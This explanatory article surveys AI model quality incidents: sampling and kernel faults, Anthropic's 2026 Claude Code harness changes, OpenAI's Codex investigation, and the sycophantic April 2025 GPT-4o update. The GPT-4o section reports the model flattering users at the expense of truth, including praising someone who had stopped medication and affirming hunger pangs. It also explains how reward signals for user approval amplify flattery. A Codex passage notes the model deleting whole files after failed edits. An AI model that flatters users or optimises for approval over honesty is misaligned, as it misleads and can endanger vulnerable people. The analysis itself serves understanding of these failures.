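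The 9.15 may largely reflect the small size of the AIME test, which has only 30 problems. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its score would vary by about nine points from one attempt to the next. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the variation was about one point. These results are consistent with rounding changing individual answers at random without making them worse on average, and they give no strong reason to think that any of the setups was inferior.

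This normal variation makes a fault like the one in top-k hard to notice. In both cases, the same prompt can give a good answer at one moment and a different one the next, depending on server load. Someone who sees only the text usually can't tell which has happened, because the difference is in the probabilities. Ordinary rounding swaps tokens that were nearly tied, while the top-k fault could remove a token that was far more probable than the others.

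Engineers can remove much of the variation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and with them all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the new kernels, which the company had not yet tuned much. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such kernels. *God Does Not Play Dice* accepts kernels written by language models only if they are batch-invariant.

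With such kernels, a difference between two runs of the same prompt on the same hardware would be a sign of a fault. Comparing runs would not reveal a fault that gives the same wrong answer every time.

### Nonsense from ChatGPT

In February 2024, ChatGPT produced gibberish, a much more conspicuous failure. A Reddit user quoted by Gizmodo described responses that started normally and then "devolve into nonsense". A persistent fault in choosing tokens would produce this pattern. Each wrong word becomes part of the text the model continues, so later words build on earlier errors, and the fault may add new ones.

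OpenAI traced the failure to what it called an optimisation of the user experience. It said that the model's language consists of numbers that stand for tokens, and that the model had chosen slightly wrong numbers. OpenAI may have meant the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary, where a number that is off by one can give an unrelated word. Gizmodo took it to mean the token probabilities. OpenAI's more technical sentence, about faulty kernels, fits either reading.

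OpenAI posted its first notice at 23:40 UTC on February 20 and had identified the problem seven minutes later. By 00:59 it was only monitoring, and at 07:14, about seven and a half hours after the first notice, it declared ChatGPT normal again. Gizmodo reports that the problem ended at 11:14 a.m. Eastern time, nine hours later than OpenAI does. Gizmodo may have meant 11:14 p.m. Pacific time, which is 07:14 UTC. OpenAI does not say when the nonsense began.

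IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, describes a similar incident in August 2026. For about 11 hours, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave some customers incomplete or malformed answers, or answers with "unexpected content". OpenAI rated the incident as minor. The notice gives no cause, so the fault may not have been in the choice of tokens. A broken connection or a formatting error could also cut an answer short.

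A second copy, Pulsetic's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), shows that the first public message already had the status "identified", although its text says that OpenAI was still investigating. The company therefore probably knew of the problem before it posted anything. It may have learned of it from an alarm, in which case the incident was not silent. Programs can detect some malformed answers automatically. For example, an application that requests data in a fixed format and gets half a record can't read it and reports an error.

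### Why gibberish ends in hours and worse word choice in weeks

The OpenAI incidents lasted hours, and the Anthropic ones lasted days or weeks. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's duration starts at the first public notice, while Anthropic's start at the faulty deployment.

| Fault | What users saw | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Nonsense | About 7.5 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, August 2026 | Incomplete or malformed answers | About 11 hours |
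| Stray characters, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | Occasional foreign characters or broken code | About 3 days |
| Stray characters, Sonnet 4 | The same | 8 days |
| Top-k fault, Haiku 3.5 | Occasional worse choice of words | About 10 days |
| Top-k fault, Opus 3 | The same | About 18 days |

A single screenshot of gibberish is strong evidence of a fault, because a model that is working correctly almost never switches to Thai halfway through an English answer. Other users and the company's engineers can see this at once. Showing that odd word choices have become more frequent takes far more data, since one odd choice proves almost nothing.

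Suppose a fault spoils one answer in a hundred. If it inserts Thai characters, a program that scans 300 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, without needing the correct answers for comparison. Now suppose the fault makes answers wrong without making them look strange, and raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, engineers would need to check the correctness of about 15,000 answers from before the fault began and another 15,000 from after.

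The stray characters on Sonnet 4 don't fit this explanation well, since they were easy to recognise and still lasted eight days. They probably lasted that long because they were rare. ChatGPT's nonsense was frequent enough to start a wave of complaints in one evening, while Anthropic says only a small subset of the people who asked questions in English might have seen a Thai greeting. The enlarged routing fault also affected Sonnet 4 during the same days, so reports of strange characters arrived among many other complaints.

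Some effects of that fault were also hard to recognise. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should catch a Thai greeting in an English answer, but would probably miss a misplaced bracket in a program, because it looks like an ordinary mistake by the model.

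## Changes in the software around the model: defaults, memory and instructions

In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. In its postmortem of April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the harness, the product software around the model. This time the servers were working properly and the weights had not changed. The three changes also affected Claude Cowork, a related product, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. They did not affect customers who called the same models through the API with their own software.

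Anthropic made all three changes to save time or tokens, but they went wrong in different ways. It lowered the default reasoning effort knowing that this would reduce quality somewhat. The deletion of the model's reasoning was a coding error. The limit on reply length contained no error, but it made the model worse at programming, which Anthropic had not expected.

| Change | Dates (2026) | Models | Intended gain | What went wrong |
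|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Mar 4–Apr 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Users preferred the better answers |
| Deleting old reasoning | Mar 26–Apr 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to an idle session | The software deleted reasoning on every turn, not once |
| Length limit | Apr 16–20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Fewer output tokens | The model wrote worse code |

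### Less thinking by default

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. At that setting, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort avoided the longest waits. In Anthropic's tests, it was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, and it let subscribers do more work before reaching their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

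"Slightly less intelligent" describes an average, which can include a large loss on a few tasks. Suppose medium effort makes no difference on nine tasks out of ten but lowers the chance of success on the tenth, a hard one, by 20 percentage points. The average falls by only two points, but someone who uses Claude Code mainly for hard problems sees a drop closer to 20. This may be why some of the angriest complaints came from heavy users with complex projects.

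Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny) that Anthropic tries not to change settings on users' behalf, so it had announced this change in a dialog and displayed the effort level the first few times people opened the program. He dated the change to March 3, a day earlier than the date in the postmortem. The change still seems to have been silent for at least one user, who replied in the same discussion that he had not known about the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work.

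Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Anthropic had made the change "quietly", but she also reported the company's reply that it was in the changelog, the public list of updates. Even a clear dialog would not have helped people on the Pro versions of Cowork and the Claude desktop app, who could not change the default at all, according to Nolan.

Anthropic announced the change, but its effect was arguably silent. Users could learn from the dialog that the model would think less, but not which later answers would be wrong as a result. Anthropic seems to have concluded that the dialog was not enough, because it later added startup notices and a visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for a single turn. Most users still stayed on medium effort.

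Claude Code had also stopped showing the model's thinking by default, which Cherny described as a change to the display only. Even if that is right, users who had been reading the thinking to catch mistakes early could no longer easily see whether it had become shorter.

On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 came out nine days later with an even higher default, xhigh.

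### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The deletion fault came from a sensible attempt to save money. Claude Code uses prompt caching, so Anthropic's servers normally process only what is new in each message. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation to make room for others, so a user who comes back after an hour has to wait and pay for the servers to process the whole conversation again.

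On March 26, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that reduced the text its servers had to process when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to leave out the model's older reasoning once, then go back to keeping all new reasoning. But the code never switched the deletion off, so after one long pause, every later request in that run of the program had the API keep only the latest block of reasoning.

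Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to find out why some invoices show the wrong date.

1. The model reads the code and finds the cause, a faulty time-zone conversion.
2. It plans a repair. It decides to leave a shared date function alone because the payroll program also uses it.
3. The programmer returns from a long lunch and asks for the repair. The model repairs the invoice code and adds an odd-looking extra step, because old invoices store local time.
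4. It writes tests.
5. The programmer asks it to tidy up the code.

In this simplified example, each turn produces one block of reasoning, labelled R1 to R5. The table shows which earlier blocks the model can see at the start of each turn.

| Turn | No deletion | Intended design | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | None |
| 2 | R1 | R1 | R1 |
| 3, after the pause | R1, R2 | R2 | R2 |
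| 4 | R1, R2, R3 | R2, R3 | R3 |
| 5 | R1, R2, R3, R4 | R2, R3, R4 | R4 |

On turn 3, the intended design and the faulty version give the same result. The fault has no effect until the second message after the pause, so someone who resumed a session and checked only the first reply would have missed it.

By turn 5, the model has lost R2, which contained its reason for leaving the shared function alone, and R3, which contained its reason for the extra step. It may now remove the step because it seems unnecessary. It may also move the repair into the shared function because that looks tidier, and break the payroll program. Either edit would look like ordinary carelessness to the programmer.

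The model's context still contained the programmer's messages and the model's own replies, commands and edits. If the model had explained the extra step in a reply or a code comment, that explanation was still available. The harm therefore depended on how much of its thinking the model had also written down elsewhere, which would vary between sessions.

The fault could also disrupt an unfinished task. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, Claude Code treated the message as a new turn and dropped reasoning from the task. Anthropic links this to the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that people reported.

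Even the intended design loses R1 in this example. In the table, R1 is assumed to stay deleted, although Anthropic's phrase "resume sending full reasoning history" could also mean that it comes back on turn 4. The intended design would therefore also have reduced quality slightly, but Anthropic does not discuss this in the postmortem.

### Why usage limits ran out faster

Many subscribers also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too soon. Anthropic believes the deletion fault caused this too.

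A prompt cache can generally reuse a conversation only up to the first change in the text. On turn 4 of the example, the servers process a conversation that includes R3 and store the results. On turn 5, the faulty software leaves R3 out, so the stored results no longer match from the place where R3 had been, and the servers process the rest again. The same thing happens on turn 6, when the software leaves out R4.

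Suppose a request has 100,000 tokens, 2,000 of them new, and a cached token counts a tenth as much towards the usage limit as a new one. If the cache works, the request counts as 98,000 × 0.1 + 2,000, or 11,800 tokens. If the servers can't reuse anything, it counts as 100,000, more than eight times as much. If they can still reuse the first half, it counts as 55,000. The missing reasoning would make the request a little shorter, but that would offset only a small part of the increase.

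If Anthropic is right about the cause, a change meant to reduce the cost of resuming idle sessions instead raised the cost of those sessions for as long as the user kept working.

The fault affected only people who resumed a session after more than an hour away. Someone with the same model and subscription who opened a new session for each task would never have encountered it. An unrelated display change also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic has not published the share of sessions affected. Its engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released the fix on April 10.

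### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. The line also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic released the change with Opus 4.7 on April 16, after several weeks of testing with a set of evaluations that turned out to be too narrow.

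Anthropic does not explain how a limit on length made the code worse. One possibility is that the text between tool calls also serves as the model's notes. In the invoice example, the model might write: "The test fails because old invoices store local time, so I'll convert it first. I won't change the shared date function, because payroll uses it too." That is 26 words, one more than the limit allows. A model that obeys the instruction has to leave something out, and then can't reread it on later turns. This can be only part of the explanation, because the wording of the instruction didn't restrict the model's separate reasoning.

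During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. On one of these evaluations, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower when the prompt included the length limit. Anthropic removed the length limit on April 20.

A drop of 3% on one evaluation is weak evidence. Anthropic does not say whether it means percentage points or how many tasks the test contained. Even on a test of 500 tasks, chance can move a score by a point or two between runs. The drop appeared on two models, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also says the instruction lowered quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it might do less harm in another prompt.

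Anthropic wrote the instruction with the wordier Opus 4.7 in mind, but older models got it too. Someone who stayed on Opus 4.6 to avoid the risks of a new release would still have been affected by the launch of Opus 4.7.

### How the changes overlapped

The lower default and the deletion fault were both active from March 26 to April 7. During that period, a user who raised the effort setting again could still have been affected by the deletion fault. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who complained about two weeks of frustrating sessions: "I set effort to max, yet it's extremely sloppy". The deletion fault could explain his experience, though nobody has shown that it affected his sessions.

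Users could therefore attribute their complaints to the announced change, although it had only partly caused them. While medium effort was still the default, Cherny advised Hacker News users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort. Another user replied that the model rushed to finish even on high effort, and Cherny asked for a bug report so that his team could check whether this was a fault or normal variation.

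InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Between the repair on April 10 and the release of the length limit on April 16, none of the three changes should have affected anyone with an up-to-date copy. Nolan's article about the complaints appeared on April 14, during this gap. People may still have been describing earlier sessions. Some may also have been running an old version, since Claude Code runs on the user's own computer and needs an update before a repair takes effect.

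Nolan also reports widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power, along with the company's denial that it degrades its models to cope with demand. All three changes would have reduced the computing power needed per task if they had worked as planned, so they are consistent with a shortage but don't prove one. Long waits and usage limits also bothered users, which is reason enough to try to reduce them.

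### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints half a year earlier but found no main cause. Public reports that Codex was getting worse had increased around the launch of GPT-5-Codex, a model made for programming, on September 15, 2025. In late October the Codex team announced a plan for the investigation, and a week later, on October 31, Tibo and the team published the results.

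The team began by collecting better reports. The day after the announcement, it released a new version of Codex's feedback command, which let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. Engineers could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that produced it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. All OpenAI employees also switched to the setup that outside customers used.

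A small group spent the whole working week proposing possible causes and testing them one by one. The team also trained statistical models to check whether people were more likely to stop using Codex with a particular version, operating system, time of day or type of server. This method is rough because people also stop for reasons other than frustration, such as lunch. It gave some support to the suspicion about older hardware, but the direct evidence came from evaluations on each type of machine.

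| What the team found | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware | Slightly worse test results | Removed it |
| Repeated summaries in long sessions | Accuracy fell with each summary | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| Failed file edits | The model sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again | Planned limits on risky sequences of edits |
| Retries with longer time limits | Some tasks took too long | Planned to improve later models |
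| A fault in constrained sampling | Answers changed language halfway through | Prepared a repair |
| Too little reuse of login checks | Up to 50 milliseconds of extra delay per request | Began a repair |

The summaries are probably the most important item, because more and more sessions were using them. When a conversation filled the context window several times, Codex could summarise an earlier summary, and any detail the first had left out was permanently lost. The timing also fits the complaints. OpenAI's September 2025 release notes for Codex 0.40.0 list GPT-5-Codex as the new default model and automatic summaries for that model at 220,000 tokens. Users who got both changes in one update could not easily tell which had made a long session worse.

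Codex had a different kind of problem with file edits. To change a file, the model writes a description of the lines to remove and add. If the description doesn't match the file, the harness prompts the model to try again, and sometimes the model deleted the whole file to write a new one. If the user interrupted before the new file was written, or the write failed, the file was missing.

Constrained sampling restricts the model's choice of tokens to those that fit a required format. A bug in OpenAI's implementation produced sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from. In Tibo's example, an answer begins in English, explaining where a program uses a certain function, and ends in Korean. The Thai greeting in Claude's answers looked similar, but it appeared because Anthropic's servers gave the wrong tokens a high probability. OpenAI's model switched languages because it had to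 continue from text that was already abnormal. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

### What the Codex team ruled out

The team tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no decline. Version 0.45 did equally well on several tests while using about 10% fewer tokens. Neither web search nor two months of changes to the prompts had made the results worse. Engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes to the API and the libraries it used. They also compared the exact tokens that different versions of the API had sent to the model over several months, and found the two harmless newline characters that way.

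Tibo and the team blamed a steady decline on a combination of small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, rather than on a single large fault. New features had encouraged some of those shifts. People were also connecting Codex to more outside tools than before, and OpenAI's tests favoured simple setups. Some users may therefore have got worse results partly because their setups had become more complicated.

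This conclusion is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether the small faults add up to the decline that users described. OpenAI reported the share of sessions affected only for the language bug, and it did not publish the test scores for the older hardware or the repeated summaries. The investigation also missed at least one fault that was large for the people it affected.

### The missing library paths

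When Codex runs a test or a script, it starts another program as a subprocess, which normally inherits Codex's environment variables, the named settings that programs can read. Two of these, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on macOS, list folders to search for shared libraries of ready-made code. A researcher might use them to point to a library for fast matrix arithmetic or GPU calculations.

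From early October 2025, Codex deleted these variables when it started, so its subprocesses never received them. Often nothing crashed, because a program that couldn't find the fast library might use a slower one or run its calculations on the CPU instead of the GPU. The same script could run much more slowly inside Codex than in the user's own terminal.

The deletion was a security measure. Codex can hold secrets such as API keys in memory, so OpenAI had earlier added an optional secure mode in the code change *Add support for CODEX_SECURE_MODE=1*. It blocked debuggers, which can read a program's memory, and deleted variables that an attacker could use to make a program load a malicious library. Codex itself didn't need the deletion on Linux. According to a comment in the code, official releases ignore such variables anyway, and the software clears them "just to be sure". OpenAI later turned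 the protection on by default in its public releases.

An outside developer, John Zachary Fitch, found the cause and reported it on GitHub, where OpenAI develops Codex, on January 8, 2026. Fitch recounts in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. In a test that depended on a fast matrix library, he measured about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, a factor of 11. He also reports that GPU work slowed by a factor of 100 to 300, but he doesn't give the underlying times.

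OpenAI's records support the core of this account. In the explanation attached to its fix, OpenAI cites Fitch's report, number 8945, and agrees that users had good reasons to expect subprocesses to inherit the variables. It says it had introduced the protection as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, OpenAI thanks Fitch by username and mentions slowdowns of more than tenfold. The fix also cites issue 8472. GitHub numbers issues in order, so someone had raised a related problem before Fitch did.

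The start date is uncertain by a few days. Fitch names version 0.43.0, released on October 1, as the first affected, while OpenAI lists the change in its notes for version 0.44.0. Those notes may cover more than one version.

Some of Fitch's other claims go further than the evidence. He writes that he "shipped" the fix, but the record of the change, preserved in a project called *Agent IDE* that was built on a copy of the Codex code, carries the name of Michael Bolin, a Codex developer. Fitch contributed the diagnosis, which was probably the harder part. He also calls the fault the main obstacle to Codex managing effective subagents, which are further copies of the model that work on parts of a task, but neither the fix nor its release note mentions subagents. And he writes that OpenAI's team had investigated for weeks, while Tibo describes about one week of full-time work on a much broader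 set of complaints.

The fault can't explain the first of those complaints, which came in September, before the fault existed. It also affected only people whose programs needed the deleted variables. The Codex team's tests of successive versions covered October, but they would have missed the fault if the test programs could find their libraries without those variables.

The slowdown may still have contributed to one of the problems the team did find. Fitch lists timeouts among the symptoms, and the Codex team had seen the model retry tasks with longer and longer time limits. At the slowdown Fitch measured, a calculation that normally takes ten seconds would take almost two minutes. If the model stopped it after one minute, it might then rewrite a working program to make it faster. Nobody has published evidence that this happened in the sessions OpenAI examined.

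## Training updates that made the model worse: the flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to be more helpful. The new version turned out to be much more sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. The retraining had changed the model's weights, whereas in the Anthropic incidents the weights stayed the same and something around them went wrong. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the incident.

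### How OpenAI updates a live model

Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, all under the same name. They mainly changed the model's personality and helpfulness. In its longer postmortem of May 2, 2025, OpenAI explains how it makes such an update.

Post-training starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

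The score combines several reward signals. One might measure whether an answer is correct, and others whether it is helpful, safe, popular with users or in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Engineers assign each signal a weighting, which sets how much it counts. The postmortem does not give these weightings.

OpenAI develops many adjustments at once. It tests each one separately, merges them into a single candidate and evaluates the result. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidates for the April update, narrowed them down to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. The clear favourite was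 a version employees called HH.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for that Friday list better problem-solving in science and mathematics, a change in when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes" to how it responds. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

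Complaints started right away. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was not good enough. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which required no retraining. Altman posted the same night that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying" (VentureBeat, 2025). The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about a day.

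The edited prompt led to some confusion about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025) published the old and new wording in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old line was not the cause, though it had looked like an obvious one, and other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt since long before the update. The new prompt was a temporary measure to restrain a model whose weights still had the problem.

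Accounts differ on which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries name one from late March 2025, known inside the company as GG, and report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Their account seems more likely because it is based on interviews with employees.

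If they are right, the rollback only partly solved the problem. GG, one of the updates that Altman had just called too sycophantic, became the default again. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't explain a pattern that lasted through the spring and summer.

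### What the flattery looked like

A Reddit user described a joke business that would sell "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply at length. When someone else asked about his own IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English, ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145.

Other replies could have done serious harm. In one test message, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was making radio signals come through the walls. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT praised the user's strength and courage and added "I'm proud of you". Gerken's BBC report, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a similar answer to a Reddit user who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Another person pretended to have an eating disorder and asked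 for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs, which ChatGPT provided.

Several of these people were testing the model and posted the most striking results. An earlier version might have given a few answers like these too. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else has published how often GPT-4o flattered people before and after the update, so the size of the change is unknown. The change itself is not in dispute, since OpenAI called the update overly flattering.

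After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but added that no evidence supported it literally. The answer was sensible, but a single reply is weak evidence of how the restored version generally behaved.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI first wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its May 2 postmortem, it explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the shift larger because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

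OpenAI calls this diagnosis an "early assessment" and writes only that each change "may have played a part". The natural test would be to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare the results, but OpenAI has not published one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, though they report no measurements either. In their account, teams examined the ingredients of HH and discovered that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

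The diagnosis also doesn't explain why GG, the March version, was flattering. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have been the cause. Earlier versions may have used such feedback in another form, since OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of training its models. Or GG's flattery may have had a different cause.

### How a new signal dilutes an old one

Adding a reward signal can change a model's behaviour even if the existing one is unchanged. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The added signal, user approval, scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the weighted sum of the two scores.

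| Weighting, main / approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Honest |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The honest answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on the main signal but 0.4 lower on approval, so its total score is lower once approval has more than a third of the weight. An engineer who tried an approval weight of 0.3 and saw no problem might not expect one at 0.4.

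The same arithmetic shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose one team adds user approval with a weight of 0.2, and another adds a signal for whether the user continues the conversation, also with a weight of 0.2. Suppose too that the second signal gives the two answers the same scores as approval does. With either change alone, the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the main signal's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering answer scores higher. OpenAI's other changes involved memory and fresher data, which are not obviously reward signals, so this is only one way separately tested changes could have combined badly.

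A difference of 0.04 in reward seems too small to matter, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that seeks high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In that case the trained model gives answer y with probability

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where p₀(y) is the probability before training, r(y) is the reward, β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula closely resembles softmax, with rewards in place of token scores.

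If the model starts out flattering in half its answers, the example gives these results:

| Weighting, main / approval | Flattering answers, β = 10 | Flattering answers, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 60% | 88% |

In the middle row, where approval has a weight of 0.3, honesty still earns more reward than flattery, but approval dilutes the main signal enough that training removes much less flattery than it would with the main signal alone. At 0.4, flattery earns more reward, so training increases it, and stronger training increases it further.

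Shapira and colleagues prove that the shift also depends on how often the model already gives each kind of answer, so a model that is nearly certain of the right answer changes little. For example, if the model had flattered in only 1% of its answers, the strongest push in the bottom row would raise this to about 7%, not 88%. They also show that a few flattering answers with extremely high rewards can increase sycophancy even if honest answers score better on average, so an engineer who compared only the average rewards would miss the problem.

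### Evidence from other models

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured this kind of trade-off on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained three versions of a Llama chatbot that differed only in the weight given to one signal, a prediction of whether the user would react to an answer with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

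| Weighting of the heart signal | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The two retrained versions were more cheerful but less helpful and less safe. In some conversations, the third version repeatedly said goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart when a conversation ends, so the model had learned to end conversations. Hearts were also a poor measure of whether an answer was factually correct.

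This is good evidence for dilution in general, because the weighting was the only difference between the versions. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because Han and colleagues used heart reactions rather than thumbs-ups and did not measure whether the model agreed with false claims. HH even had the opposite habit of being too eager to keep the conversation going, according to OpenAI's testers.

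*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and concluded that human preferences were one of several causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers and found a weaker preference for agreement than that conclusion suggests. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, with no difference in the rest. A collection with annotators from five countries showed almost no preference for agreement.

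Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, since the user was often right. But when Chatbot Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer grew to 23.4 points. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest comparison to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which also come from ordinary users judging answers to their own questions.

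Memory may have contributed more to the sycophancy than OpenAI's postmortem suggests. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. HH changed when GPT-4o saved memories, which could have altered the information about users available to the model. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT presented those memories to the model in a similar way.

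### The decision to launch

HH passed most of its checks, with generally good results on OpenAI's evaluations, including those of behaviour. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then, the number of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

Some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation that could have confirmed or dismissed this impression, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not yet use that research in launch decisions. Anthropic had already built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

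Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test. Each side also has a reason to remember the warning as it does, because OpenAI released the update anyway and the employees were proved right.

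OpenAI chose favourable numbers over a subjective impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The choice was easier because its process treated personality as less important. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and there was no comparable test for whether the model was too agreeable with everyone else. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively.

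### The goblins

OpenAI has much better evidence for what caused its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word in their check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

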